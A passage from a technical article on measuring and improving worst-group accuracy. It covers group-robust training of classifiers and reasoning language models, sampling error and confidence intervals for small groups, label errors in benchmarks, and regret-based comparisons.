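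The methods consistently raised worst-group accuracy above that of ordinary training when the shift involved a spurious correlation or a shortage of examples of one class. They raised it only a little when some attributes were rare, and not at all when the test included attributes absent from training.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues divided each network into the part that turns an input into features and the final part that uses those features to choose an answer, then rebalanced the training of each part separately. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy in percentage points.

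| Problem in the training data | Rebalance the features | Rebalance the final part |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare classes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attributes | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Missing attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

When the training data contain a spurious correlation, an ordinary network seems to learn useful features but give the shortcut too much weight, which is fairly easy to correct. Rebalancing fails when attributes are missing from the data, because it can't supply the missing examples. Pretraining the network on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy. This supports the claim that better systems improve more widely, at least when the improvement comes from broader training data.

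On six datasets, choosing a model by its overall accuracy gave a worst-group score 15.0 points lower on average than choosing with perfect knowledge of that score. The loss ranged from 1.9 points on photographs of cats and dogs to 30.9 on one collection of X-rays. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class lost only 1.8 points on average and required no attribute labels. For a yes-or-no task, this means measuring each model's accuracy separately on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases, then choosing the model whose lower score is highest.

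Higher worst-group accuracy also tended to go with lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any class. *Precision* is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of true cases that it finds. When every query in a group has the same correct answer, as in "sick patients under 60", accuracy on the group is a form of recall, so it does not count the healthy patients the system wrongly calls sick.

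Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and that a developer makes a classifier quicker to answer "sick".

| | Cautious | Quicker to answer "sick" |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 860 of 900 | 765 of 900 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Average accuracy | 92% | 85% |
| Precision for "sick" | 60% | 39% |

False alarms are a small share of the 900 healthy patients but a large share of the positive answers. The change may still be worthwhile if missing an illness is much worse than ordering another test. But the developer has only moved the threshold, so the classifier is no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A large gain in worst-group accuracy on an unbalanced task should therefore be reported together with precision.

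### Training language models to reason

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, but in 2026 researchers began to apply the same ideas to language models that solve problems step by step. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times, grades the answers automatically, and makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The "group" in the name is the set of attempts at one problem, not a group of queries. If the attempts are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem because no attempt is better than another.

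Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped problems by how difficult they were for the model being trained. During training they tracked each problem's pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight tries, and sorted the problems into ten groups by this rate. A problem changes group as the model improves, but only once its rate has clearly crossed a boundary, so that random variation doesn't move it back and forth.

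They tested two uses of these groups. One method works like Group DRO, giving problems in groups with a high average loss more influence on each update. The other changes the number of attempts per problem in each group, keeping the overall average at four, and leaves the problems' influence unchanged. In theory, the best number of attempts is proportional to the square root of the variance of the group's training signal, so a group with four times the variance should get twice as many attempts.

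The table shows results for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The averages are plain means over six sets of benchmark scores in mathematics and science. AIME, a mathematics competition, had the lowest score of the six for every model.

| Model and training | Average | AIME | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 25.8% | 5.4% | 50.7% |
| 1.7B, more influence | 29.7% | 6.9% | 55.7% |
| 1.7B, more attempts | 30.0% | 7.5% | 56.1% |
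| 4B, GRPO | 38.0% | 11.3% | 56.3% |
| 4B, more influence | 43.6% | 12.9% | 63.7% |
| 4B, more attempts | 43.5% | 14.0% | 62.3% |
| 8B, GRPO | 43.6% | 14.4% | 62.0% |
| 8B, more influence | 46.9% | 16.0% | 67.6% |
| 8B, more attempts | 46.1% | 15.6% | 67.8% |

Both methods raised every benchmark score at every size, so gains on the harder problems did not lower the average. The AIME score rose by fewer points than the average, but by at least as large a proportion. The 8B model's gain from 14.4% to 16.0% is only about eight more correct answers in 480 attempts. In a separate small study on MATH, a set of competition problems, the method that changes influence raised worst-group accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6%.

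These gains may not come from focusing on the hardest problems, since the largest weights tended to go to problems with a pass@8 of 60–90%. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason in *Multi-Task GRPO*. GRPO's loss can be zero whether every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, so a method that prioritizes high loss can overlook a group on which the model fails completely.

Training mainly on problems a model can solve may still help it learn. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained three models on problems of different difficulty. Training on medium problems gave the best averages, 0.45 to 0.96 points higher than training on all problems, while training only on the hardest problems lowered the averages by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points. The models rarely or never solved the hardest problems, so they had few correct attempts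 to learn from.

Ordinary GRPO already adjusts for difficulty to some extent. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the problem's influence is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), because GRPO divides each grade by the standard deviation of the grades. Without that division, the influence would be proportional to p(1 − p). A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has a fifth of the influence of one that it solves half the time, instead of a twenty-fifth. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculated the effect for 215,608 mathematics problems and found that the division raised the share of influence going to problems of extreme difficulty from 13.9% to 24.7%. The baseline for new methods meant to help with hard problems therefore already favours those problems a little.

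Ramesh and colleagues grouped problems by task instead, such as number puzzles, logic puzzles and finding the rule behind a pattern. They set the weights using the model's actual success on each task, which avoids the confusion between complete success and complete failure. But when they aimed only at the worst task, nearly all the weight went to one task until another became worse, and the model almost stopped training on number puzzles. They therefore also took account of how fast each task was improving, so that a weak task that was already improving quickly received less extra weight. (For the same reason, *STaR-DRO* (2026), a method for extracting structured information from text, spreads weight over several persistently hard groups.)

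Ramesh and colleagues needed a second correction because weak tasks produce many problems with no correct attempts. Suppose that a weak task and a stronger one each supply half the problems, but 80% of the weak task's problems and 20% of the stronger task's are useless for training. The weak task then supplies only a fifth of the useful problems. Ramesh and colleagues therefore keep sampling until each task's share of the useful problems matches its intended share.

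With both corrections, accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, while average accuracy remained competitive. In the test with three tasks, the model also needed half as many training steps to reach 50% on its worst task. The gain over DAPO is probably a better measure of what the task weights add, because DAPO already discards problems the model learns nothing from.

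*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applied the idea within answers, giving more weight to passages that are difficult for a model. This raised accuracy by 4.4 points on a set of mathematics problems and 2.7 points on a programming test, compared with the same training without the extra weight. Both gains are in average accuracy, so they don't show whether accuracy improved on the weakest kind of query.

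In these experiments, the worst-group score and the average could rise together, probably because ordinary training wasted effort on problems the models had already mastered or could not yet learn from. The models Panaganti and Ramesh tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and a leading model with more thorough training may have less waste to remove. Panaganti and colleagues also did not systematically test their models on new kinds of problem, where Yang and colleagues had found that reweighting gave classifiers no benefit.

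## Sampling error in group results

Some of the gains and gaps described so far amount to a few answers, such as the eight that account for one model's higher score on AIME. A test contains only some of the queries that users might send, so its score differs from the system's true accuracy partly by chance. This *sampling error* is larger for a group than for the whole test, and it affects a worst-group score more than the score of a group chosen in advance.

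### Intervals for a single group

If a system gets a share p of n independent queries right, the typical size of the sampling error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). System A's standard error is 0.8 points for its average accuracy and 7.1 points for its accuracy on queries with irrelevant information. That group has a twentieth of the queries, which makes the error 4.5 times as large. System A's accuracy on the group is also near 50%, where results vary most, and this nearly doubles the error again.

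A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of tests. The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for small groups. A system that got all 50 queries right would have an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and gives 92.9% to 100%. Its formula is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

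with z = 1.96. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for testing medical-imaging models group by group, use it for accuracy and similar measures.

| Group | Queries | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 600 | 96.5–98.9% | 90.7–94.8% |
| Two steps | 250 | 88.0–94.8% | 85.7–93.1% |
| Three steps | 100 | 71.1–86.7% | 77.9–91.5% |
| Irrelevant information | 50 | 36.6–63.4% | 64.8–87.2% |
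| All queries | 1,000 | 90.5–93.8% | 88.8–92.4% |

The intervals for the last group don't overlap, so B's lead there is unlikely to be due to chance. But B's intervals for three-step queries and queries with irrelevant information overlap a good deal, so the test doesn't show which of the two is B's worst group.

### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on each of 20 groups, and a test has 50 queries from each. Each group's score has a standard error of 4.2 points, and the worst-group score comes from the unluckiest group. The lowest of 20 values from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected worst-group score is about 82% (81.5% by exact calculation), even though true accuracy is 90% on every group. The observed spread is about 4 points, although the true spread is zero.

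Dividing the same 1,000 queries into more groups makes both errors worse, because each group is smaller and more groups could score low by chance.

| Division of 1,000 queries | Expected worst group | Typical observed spread |
|---|---|---|
| 4 groups of 250 | 88.0% | 1.6 points |
| 10 groups of 100 | 85.4% | 2.8 points |
| 20 groups of 50 | 82.1% | 4.1 points |

The bias is small when one group is far behind the others, because the same group then comes last regardless of sampling error. A's 50% is therefore almost unbiased. If B's true accuracies equalled its measured ones, its worst-group score would be less than half a point too low on average.

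Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) studied how worst-group accuracy changes as the number of groups grows in *Stylized Meta-Album*. They used software to redraw photographs in different styles, such as clouds or Chinese painting, and treated each combination of subject and style as a group. K subjects and K styles give K² groups, so raising K from 2 to 12 increases the number of groups from 4 to 144. In training, each subject appeared mostly in one style, but the test set had equal numbers of images from every combination.

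On two of the eight datasets, textures and aeroplanes, worst-group accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero as K grew. Accuracy over all groups stayed relatively high on several datasets where this happened. Mussard and colleagues explain part of the fall with a formula for the expected minimum of k groups that differ only by chance:

mean − standard deviation × √(2 ln k)

This is accurate only when k is very large. For 20 groups of 50 it gives 79.6%, about two points too low. Sampling error is only one reason for the fall. With more groups, one is more likely to be truly hard, and a model that must choose among 12 subjects has a harder task than one choosing between two.

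The noise also makes it hard to choose between versions of a model. Mussard and colleagues suggest choosing the version with the best average over the M worst groups, and they tested M = 3. They trained models with Idrissi and colleagues' method, which discards examples until all groups are the same size, and compared three ways of choosing the settings on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data with 64 groups.

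| Dataset | Chosen by average | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Satellite images | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing by the three worst groups beat choosing by the single worst group on five of the six datasets, even though the final score was the worst group's score. Choosing by average accuracy also beat choosing by the single worst group on four of the six. With 16 groups, choosing by the three worst was better on only three datasets, so the benefit seems to depend on having many groups.

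The average of the three worst groups is steadier than the minimum, but it is still too low. In the example with 20 equal groups, its expected value is about 84%.

### Removing the noise from the spread

The spread is easier to correct than the minimum. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that chance inflates all the common measures of differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst. For the variance, they can calculate by how much. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the squared standard errors, so

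corrected variance = observed variance − mean squared standard error

This version divides by k − 1 when calculating the observed variance. In the example with 20 equal groups, the average observed variance and the squared standard error are both 18, so subtracting one from the other leaves zero. For system B, the observed variance is 42.3 and the mean squared standard error is 12.8, so its spread falls from 6.5 points to 5.4. System A's spread falls only from 21.4 to 20.9 because most of it comes from real differences between groups. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues report zero.

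Without the correction, comparing two ways of grouping can be misleading. If a classifier is equally accurate for everybody, its accuracy will appear more uneven across 40 languages than across 15 age bands when each grouping divides the same people evenly.

An interval for the spread needs a further correction. Researchers often calculate intervals with the *bootstrap*, which recalculates the score on a new test set drawn at random from the old one, with repeats allowed. After many draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The original scores already contain sampling error, and each draw adds more, so the bootstrap makes groups look even further apart. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract almost twice the usual amount from the result of each draw. They tested the correction on 100 simulated groups of 50, and the table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

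| True group accuracies | No correction | Usual correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Evenly spaced from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The correction can change whether a model appears to perform differently across groups. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between races and between age groups in the share of high earners the model recognised. With the double correction, the intervals included zero, so the results were consistent with equal performance.

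### Intervals for the minimum

The bootstrap has the same weakness when applied to a worst-group score. In the example with 20 equal groups, the true minimum is 90% and the observed minimum is about 82%, but the bootstrap minimums would average about 79%. The interval's upper end would typically be around 84%, below the true value.

Researchers use it nonetheless. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, applied it to models that predict which hospital patients will die. Their score was the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The youngest and oldest age groups tied for the worst score, 0.73, but the interval was 0.64 to 0.80 for the youngest and 0.70 to 0.75 for the oldest. For a score like this, the width of the interval depends more on the number of rare outcomes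 than on the size of the group. The youngest group had about 25,000 patients in the full data, but only about 170 died, compared with over 1,400 in the oldest group.

Repeating the experiment doesn't remove the bias either. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), on training AI systems from people's preferences, finds the worst group in each of many random splits of the data and averages the results. The average is steadier, but the group that scores worst in each split may still do so partly by chance. The paper states that its intervals are approximate and don't account for how the researchers chose the groups.

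A simpler way to set a floor is to calculate a lower bound for each group that is too high in only 5% of tests, and take the lowest. This is safe for any number of groups, because in 95% of tests the bound for the truly worst group is below that group's accuracy, and the lowest bound cannot be above that bound. Wilson bounds give a floor of 38.7% for A and 67.1% for B, which are more defensible figures for planning than 50% and 78%.

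Showing that a weak group exists requires an upper bound on each group's accuracy, and the number of groups then matters. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) deals with the reverse problem, a maximum over regions of a dataset, which noise pushes upwards. It calculates a 5% lower bound for each region and takes the highest. The equivalent for accuracy is the lowest upper bound. If the worst of 20 equal groups scores 82%, its 5% upper bound is 89.2%, which wrongly implies that some group is below 90%. Dividing the 5% by the number of groups raises the bound to 92.5% and removes the false alarm.

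### Borrowing strength from other groups

Groups are often small when researchers combine attributes. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of age, sex and race had fewer than ten patients. Researchers often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the failures they are looking for.

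One alternative is to estimate each group's accuracy partly from other groups. A simple version, known as empirical Bayes, moves each score towards the mean:

estimate = mean + w × (score − mean), where w = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error)

For B's queries with irrelevant information, the corrected variance is 29.5 and the squared standard error is 34.3, so w is 0.46. The estimate rises from 78% to 82.7%. For A, the same calculation only raises 50% to 53.1%, because A's groups clearly differ. (Four groups are too few to estimate the true variance well, so this is only an illustration.)

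Herlihy and colleagues use more information than the overall mean. Their structured regression works as follows:

1. Describe each group's true score as a baseline plus effects for its age, sex and race, plus a term for that particular combination. Other features can be added, such as the patients' average number of hospital visits.
2. Fit these effects to the observed scores, giving less weight to groups with larger standard errors.
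3. Penalise large effects. With no penalty the estimates equal the raw scores, and with a very large one every group gets the same estimate.
4. Choose the penalty that best predicts results on data left out of the fit.

The estimate for older Hispanic women can therefore draw on results for other women, other older patients and other Hispanic patients. Herlihy and colleagues checked the method by drawing sets of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions, so that they knew the right answers. Its estimates were much more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of up to 25 patients. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Empirical Bayes gave similarly accurate estimates, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for it.

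*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses similar effects but sets the amount of smoothing with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that predicts the error of the smoothed scores from the scores themselves. The method therefore doesn't need to set any data aside. It can also use results from other customers of the same model, who only have to share their group averages and counts.

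They tested this on a model that predicts income, trained on data from California and evaluated separately in 50 other states and territories. When each state or territory had only a tenth of its data, using results from the others typically halved the error of the group estimates. In two of the 50 states and territories, the estimates were worse than the raw scores. In tests on speech recognition and income prediction, adding data from one more customer was enough to beat every method that used one customer's data alone.

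These methods are more accurate on average because they treat unusual scores as partly luck, which is a problem when a group's accuracy really is unusual. Suppose that a system is right 90% of the time overall, that true group accuracies typically differ from this average by 5 points, and that the system gets only 3 of 6 queries right in one group. Empirical Bayes would use a w of about 0.14 and estimate the group's accuracy at 84%, reducing the shortfall from 40 points to 6. Structured regression can do better if the failure also affects related groups, but not if it occurs only in that group.

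Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes groups look more equal and could make conclusions about fairness too optimistic. Anyone using these methods should therefore publish the raw counts beside the smoothed estimates, and treat a very low raw score in a tiny group as a reason to collect more queries from it.

### Comparing two systems

When two systems answer the same queries, comparing them query by query is more precise than comparing their overall scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that the same questions tend to be hard for different systems, so a test with too many hard questions lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes less. In one of Miller's examples, comparing by query reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

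On the 50 queries with irrelevant information, B leads A by 28 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of 10 to 46 points for this lead. If only B is right on 16 of the queries and only A is right on 2, the paired differences give a narrower interval of 13 to 43 points.

A's lead of 1.5 points in average accuracy is much less certain. The interval is −0.9 to 3.9 points if we treat the scores as independent. The group scores imply that the systems had different results on at least 55 of the 1,000 queries. Even if they differed on only 55, the paired interval would barely exclude zero. So the 50 queries in the weak group provide stronger evidence for B's lead there than all 1,000 provide for A's lead on average.

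Pairing by query doesn't work directly if the two systems have different worst groups. In that case one can draw bootstrap samples of the whole test and calculate both systems' worst-group scores on each sample, as Pfohl and colleagues did to compare training methods. The downward biases in the two scores partly cancel if the systems have similar patterns of group accuracy, but not if one has a single weak group and the other has many nearly tied for worst.

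### Testing many groups

Testing 20 independent groups for a difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the significance threshold for each test to 0.05/20, or 0.25%.

Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more real differences. It sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no difference. The smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The method stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, so it suits a first search for weak groups when a follow-up check is planned.

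A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison made, including unpublished ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore applies Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg to all pairs of models at once. Sutariya and Petersen warn against looking at the results and then testing only the groups that stand out.

Their own toolbox compares each group with people who differ on every attribute that defines it. For example, it compares women under 25 with patients who are neither female nor under 25. This requires far fewer tests than comparing all pairs of groups, but a significant result doesn't show whether age, sex or the combination is responsible.

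### Repeated runs and related questions

Running each query several times produces more answers but adds no new queries. Five runs of the 50 queries that contain irrelevant information give 250 answers, but an interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow if users will send different queries.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect with 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs of each. They express the variance of a score as

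(variance between problems + variance within problems / runs) / number of problems

More runs reduce only the variance between answers to the same query. For the typical model, about three-quarters of the variance in individual results came from differences between problems. At that ratio, 250 answers to 50 queries give about the same precision as 63 independent answers. Compared with one run per query, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes their answers less varied, so repetition may help more at higher temperatures.

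Pooling all the runs made intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for describing results on the same 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs to find out how much the answers vary, then using the rest of the budget on new problems.

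Treating variants of one question as independent can also make the standard error too small. MGSM, a maths test, asks each of its 250 questions in ten languages. Miller found that treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while allowing for the correlation between versions of the same question gave 1.62. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

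The remedy is to treat each question family as a single unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping all their paraphrases together. In other tests, the unit may be a person. Herlihy and colleagues analysed 4,282 speech-recognition test recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, race and gender appeared to have a combined effect on errors beyond their separate effects. After they averaged each speaker's results, the evidence for a combined effect disappeared, but the separate effects remained.

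### How many queries a group needs

To detect a drop from accuracy p₁ to p₂ in one group, using separate samples before and after the change, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

queries. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If B's accuracy on queries with irrelevant information falls from 78% to 68%, n is 7.85 × 0.3892 / 0.01, or 306.

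| Design | From 90% to 80% | From 78% to 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, one group | 197 each | 306 each |
| Separate samples, 20 groups with Bonferroni correction | 374 each per group | 582 each per group |
| Same queries both times, 20% of results change | 150 | 150 |

The last row applies when a developer tests an old and a new version of a system on the same queries. It assumes that the update changes 15% of the answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. If more answers change in both directions, the test needs more queries. For example, it needs 228 queries if 20% change from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right.

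With only 50 queries in each sample, B's accuracy would have to fall by about 26 points, from 78% to 52%, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Enlarging a random sample is inefficient, because a group that makes up 5% of traffic supplies 306 queries only once the sample reaches about 6,100. It takes far fewer queries to sample the weak group deliberately, then weight its accuracy by its real share of traffic when calculating the average.

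## When a worst-group score misleads despite enough data

A worst-group score can mislead even when a developer has tested enough queries to make sampling error negligible. Queries inside a group may change, or precision may fall. Some groups are also harder than others for any system, and methods that do well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Papers use the name "worst-group accuracy" for different quantities, and developers can influence the score through their choice of groups.

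### Groups that no system can answer well

Ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys can limit the accuracy that any system can reach on a group. If that limit is 60% for one group, no system can have a worst-group score above 60%. For a system that reaches this limit, accuracy on another group could fall from 95% to 61% without changing the worst-group score.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 questions from each subject in MMLU. Virology was a group of this kind, with 57% of its questions flawed, most often because the answer key was wrong. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 405B, a leading downloadable model at the time, on the five subjects with the most errors.

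| Subject | All questions | Valid questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57% | 93% |
| College chemistry | 60% | 76% |
| Professional law | 70% | 72% |
| Human sexuality | 86% | 91% |
| Logical fallacies | 92% | 96% |

Without the flawed questions, virology ranks as the model's second-strongest subject of the five and law as its weakest. With them, virology ranks last. All ten models in the comparison scored between 55% and 60% on virology with the flawed questions and between 86% and 93% without them.

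Gema and colleagues report that this model rose from 16th to first in virology, but the improvement is smaller than the change in rank suggests. The first ranking covers many more models than the second, which covers only ten and has four tied for first. With only 43 valid questions left, the whole range from 86% to 93% is a difference of three correct answers.

Groups built from queries that models get wrong are especially likely to contain labelling errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied 50,000 ImageNet photographs that people had relabelled from scratch. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all the photographs, but for 61% of those that 66 classifiers all got wrong. A program that looks for clusters of errors could therefore find a "weak group" that consists mostly of mislabelled examples.

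Human checking can probably prevent much of this. The makers of ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one classifier had misclassified, asked people to keep only clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Bad labels also don't always change a ranking. Another test, ImageNet-Hard, comes partly from ImageNet. In that part, 32% of photographs had no correct label, but correcting the labels moved none of the top ten models by more than two places.

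Wrong labels are a greater risk when scores are close. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) warns that they can decide the order of the leading systems once those systems are within a point of one another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older tests, such as the maths collection GSM8K, had spread to newer benchmarks that reused their questions.

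### Measuring the shortfall

One remedy is to compare a system's accuracy on each group with the best attainable accuracy on that group. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) call the shortfall *regret* in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. *Minimax regret* means choosing the system whose largest regret across the groups is smallest.

Suppose a fifth of the queries with irrelevant information are too ambiguous for any system to answer reliably, which limits accuracy on that group to 80%. The developer of system B is considering an update that improves accuracy on three-step queries but slightly lowers it on this group.

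| Group | Attainable | B | Updated B | Shortfall of B | Shortfall of updated B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 99% | 93% | 93% | 6 | 6 |
| Two steps | 98% | 90% | 90% | 8 | 8 |
| Three steps | 97% | 86% | 94% | 11 | 3 |
| Irrelevant information | 80% | 78% | 76% | 2 | 4 |

The current version has the higher worst-group score, 78% against 76%, but the update has the smaller maximum shortfall, 8 points against 11. This is because the update gains 8 points on a group with plenty of room for improvement and loses 2 on a group with almost none.

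The same problem can affect training. In an example from Agarwal and Zhang, a model must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its answer for both of two groups. The correct answer is always 0.1 in the first group and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the second. The model's loss is the squared error.

| Answer | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
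| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Training for the worst group selects 0.6 because it has the smaller maximum loss. But the second group's loss would be 0.25 even with the ideal answer of 0.5, because nobody can predict a coin toss. Choosing 0.6 lowers that group's loss by 0.03 but raises the first group's by 0.21.

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, explain why this happens with squared error. A model's loss on a group has two parts:

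loss = average squared distance from the ideal prediction + noise

A noisy group can have the highest loss even if the model's predictions for it are nearly ideal, so noise can distort comparisons between groups. It doesn't affect comparisons between models on one group, because it is the same for every model. Subtracting the lowest attainable loss from each group's loss removes the effect of the noise.

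More recent theory supports using regret, at least for some problems. Nietert and Kuhn (*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, 2026) prove that when the data have many dimensions, minimizing worst-case loss can produce much higher regret than necessary, while minimizing worst-case regret achieves the best possible rate. For very small shifts, both approaches achieve that rate.

Minimax regret can also lead to a poor choice. The table shows another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, restated as accuracies. The best attainable accuracy is 100% on the first group and 60% on the second, but no single model achieves both.

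| Model | First group | Second group | Worst group | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| 3 | 49% | 60% | 49% | 51 |

Minimax regret selects model 2, which is 1 point better than model 3 on the first group and 50 points worse on the second. The worst-group score selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Regret is misleading here because it measures each model's shortfall on the first group from a 100% score that only a model useless to the second group can reach.

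The raw score is also worth keeping more generally, because users who send ambiguous queries get wrong answers even when there is a good reason for the errors. A company planning for a change in the mix of queries needs to know that B's accuracy may fall to 78%. Attainable accuracy can also change, since a system could ask what the user meant, just as a hospital could order another test for a patient whose outcome is hard to predict. Someone who saw only the 2-point shortfall might overlook this and conclude that there is little left to fix.

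This defence doesn't apply when the answer key is wrong. If the key is wrong for 40% of a group's questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores only 60%. The developer should correct the key, which makes the raw score meaningful again.

### Estimating the attainable level

Nobody knows the attainable accuracy exactly, but there are several ways to estimate it. Konti and colleagues, in their 2026 work on patients who have had different medical tests, estimate the lowest attainable loss for each group as follows:

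1. Divide the group's examples into several parts and set one part aside.
2. Try several kinds of model on the remaining examples, and keep the kind that predicts best.
3. Measure its loss on the part set aside, then repeat for the other parts and take the average.
4. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for small groups.

The margin makes the target more demanding. Without it, a target that was too easy by chance would make a group's shortfall look smaller than it is, and training would neglect that group. On three medical datasets, the full method lowered worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods. Part of that gain may come from a separate feature that lets small groups learn from larger ones.

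This kind of estimate depends on the models tried. A better model may exceed it, and a small group may have too few examples to train a good model of its own.

Another approach is to check a sample of the labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), a test of whether a program can tell when a caller has finished speaking, estimates that labels are 99.3% accurate where two sources agree and 93.5% accurate where they disagree. Over the whole test, labelling errors would limit even a perfect program to about 97.1%. The best model scored 86.1%, so bad labels don't explain most of its errors. The estimates come from one person listening to 197 clips, and they don't account for questions that are impossible to answer.

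The simplest estimate is the best score any system has achieved on each group. For A and B, the best scores on the four groups are 98%, 92%, 86% and 78%, so A falls short by at most 28 points and B by at most 5. But if every system fails on a group for the same reason, none of them appears to fall short.

Developers can also use any of these estimates to excuse poor results. If A's developer claimed that no system could score above 52% on queries with irrelevant information, A's shortfall there would be only 2 points. B's 78% on those queries disproves the claim, but often no other system has scored high enough to do so. A shortfall is therefore most useful for deciding where to improve a system, and reports should show it beside the raw score and the evidence for the attainable level.

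### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Developers often choose a training method because it gave a high worst-group score on a public benchmark, but the best method on one benchmark can be among the worst on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares results published by Yang and colleagues. DFR, which retrains only the final part of a network, was the best method on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds on land and water. It was second-worst on NICO++, which has photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass or dim light.

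Across all the methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated. (The top place is not very secure, however. Another table in the same paper gives LISA as the best method on Waterbirds.)

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training produces clearly different accuracies across groups. Otherwise there is no real worst group to help.
- Different methods get different worst-group scores.
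- The benchmark agrees most closely with other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

To judge similarity, they measure how much a spurious correlation adds to a benchmark's difficulty. They train one model in the ordinary way and another that gives more weight to small groups. They then calculate

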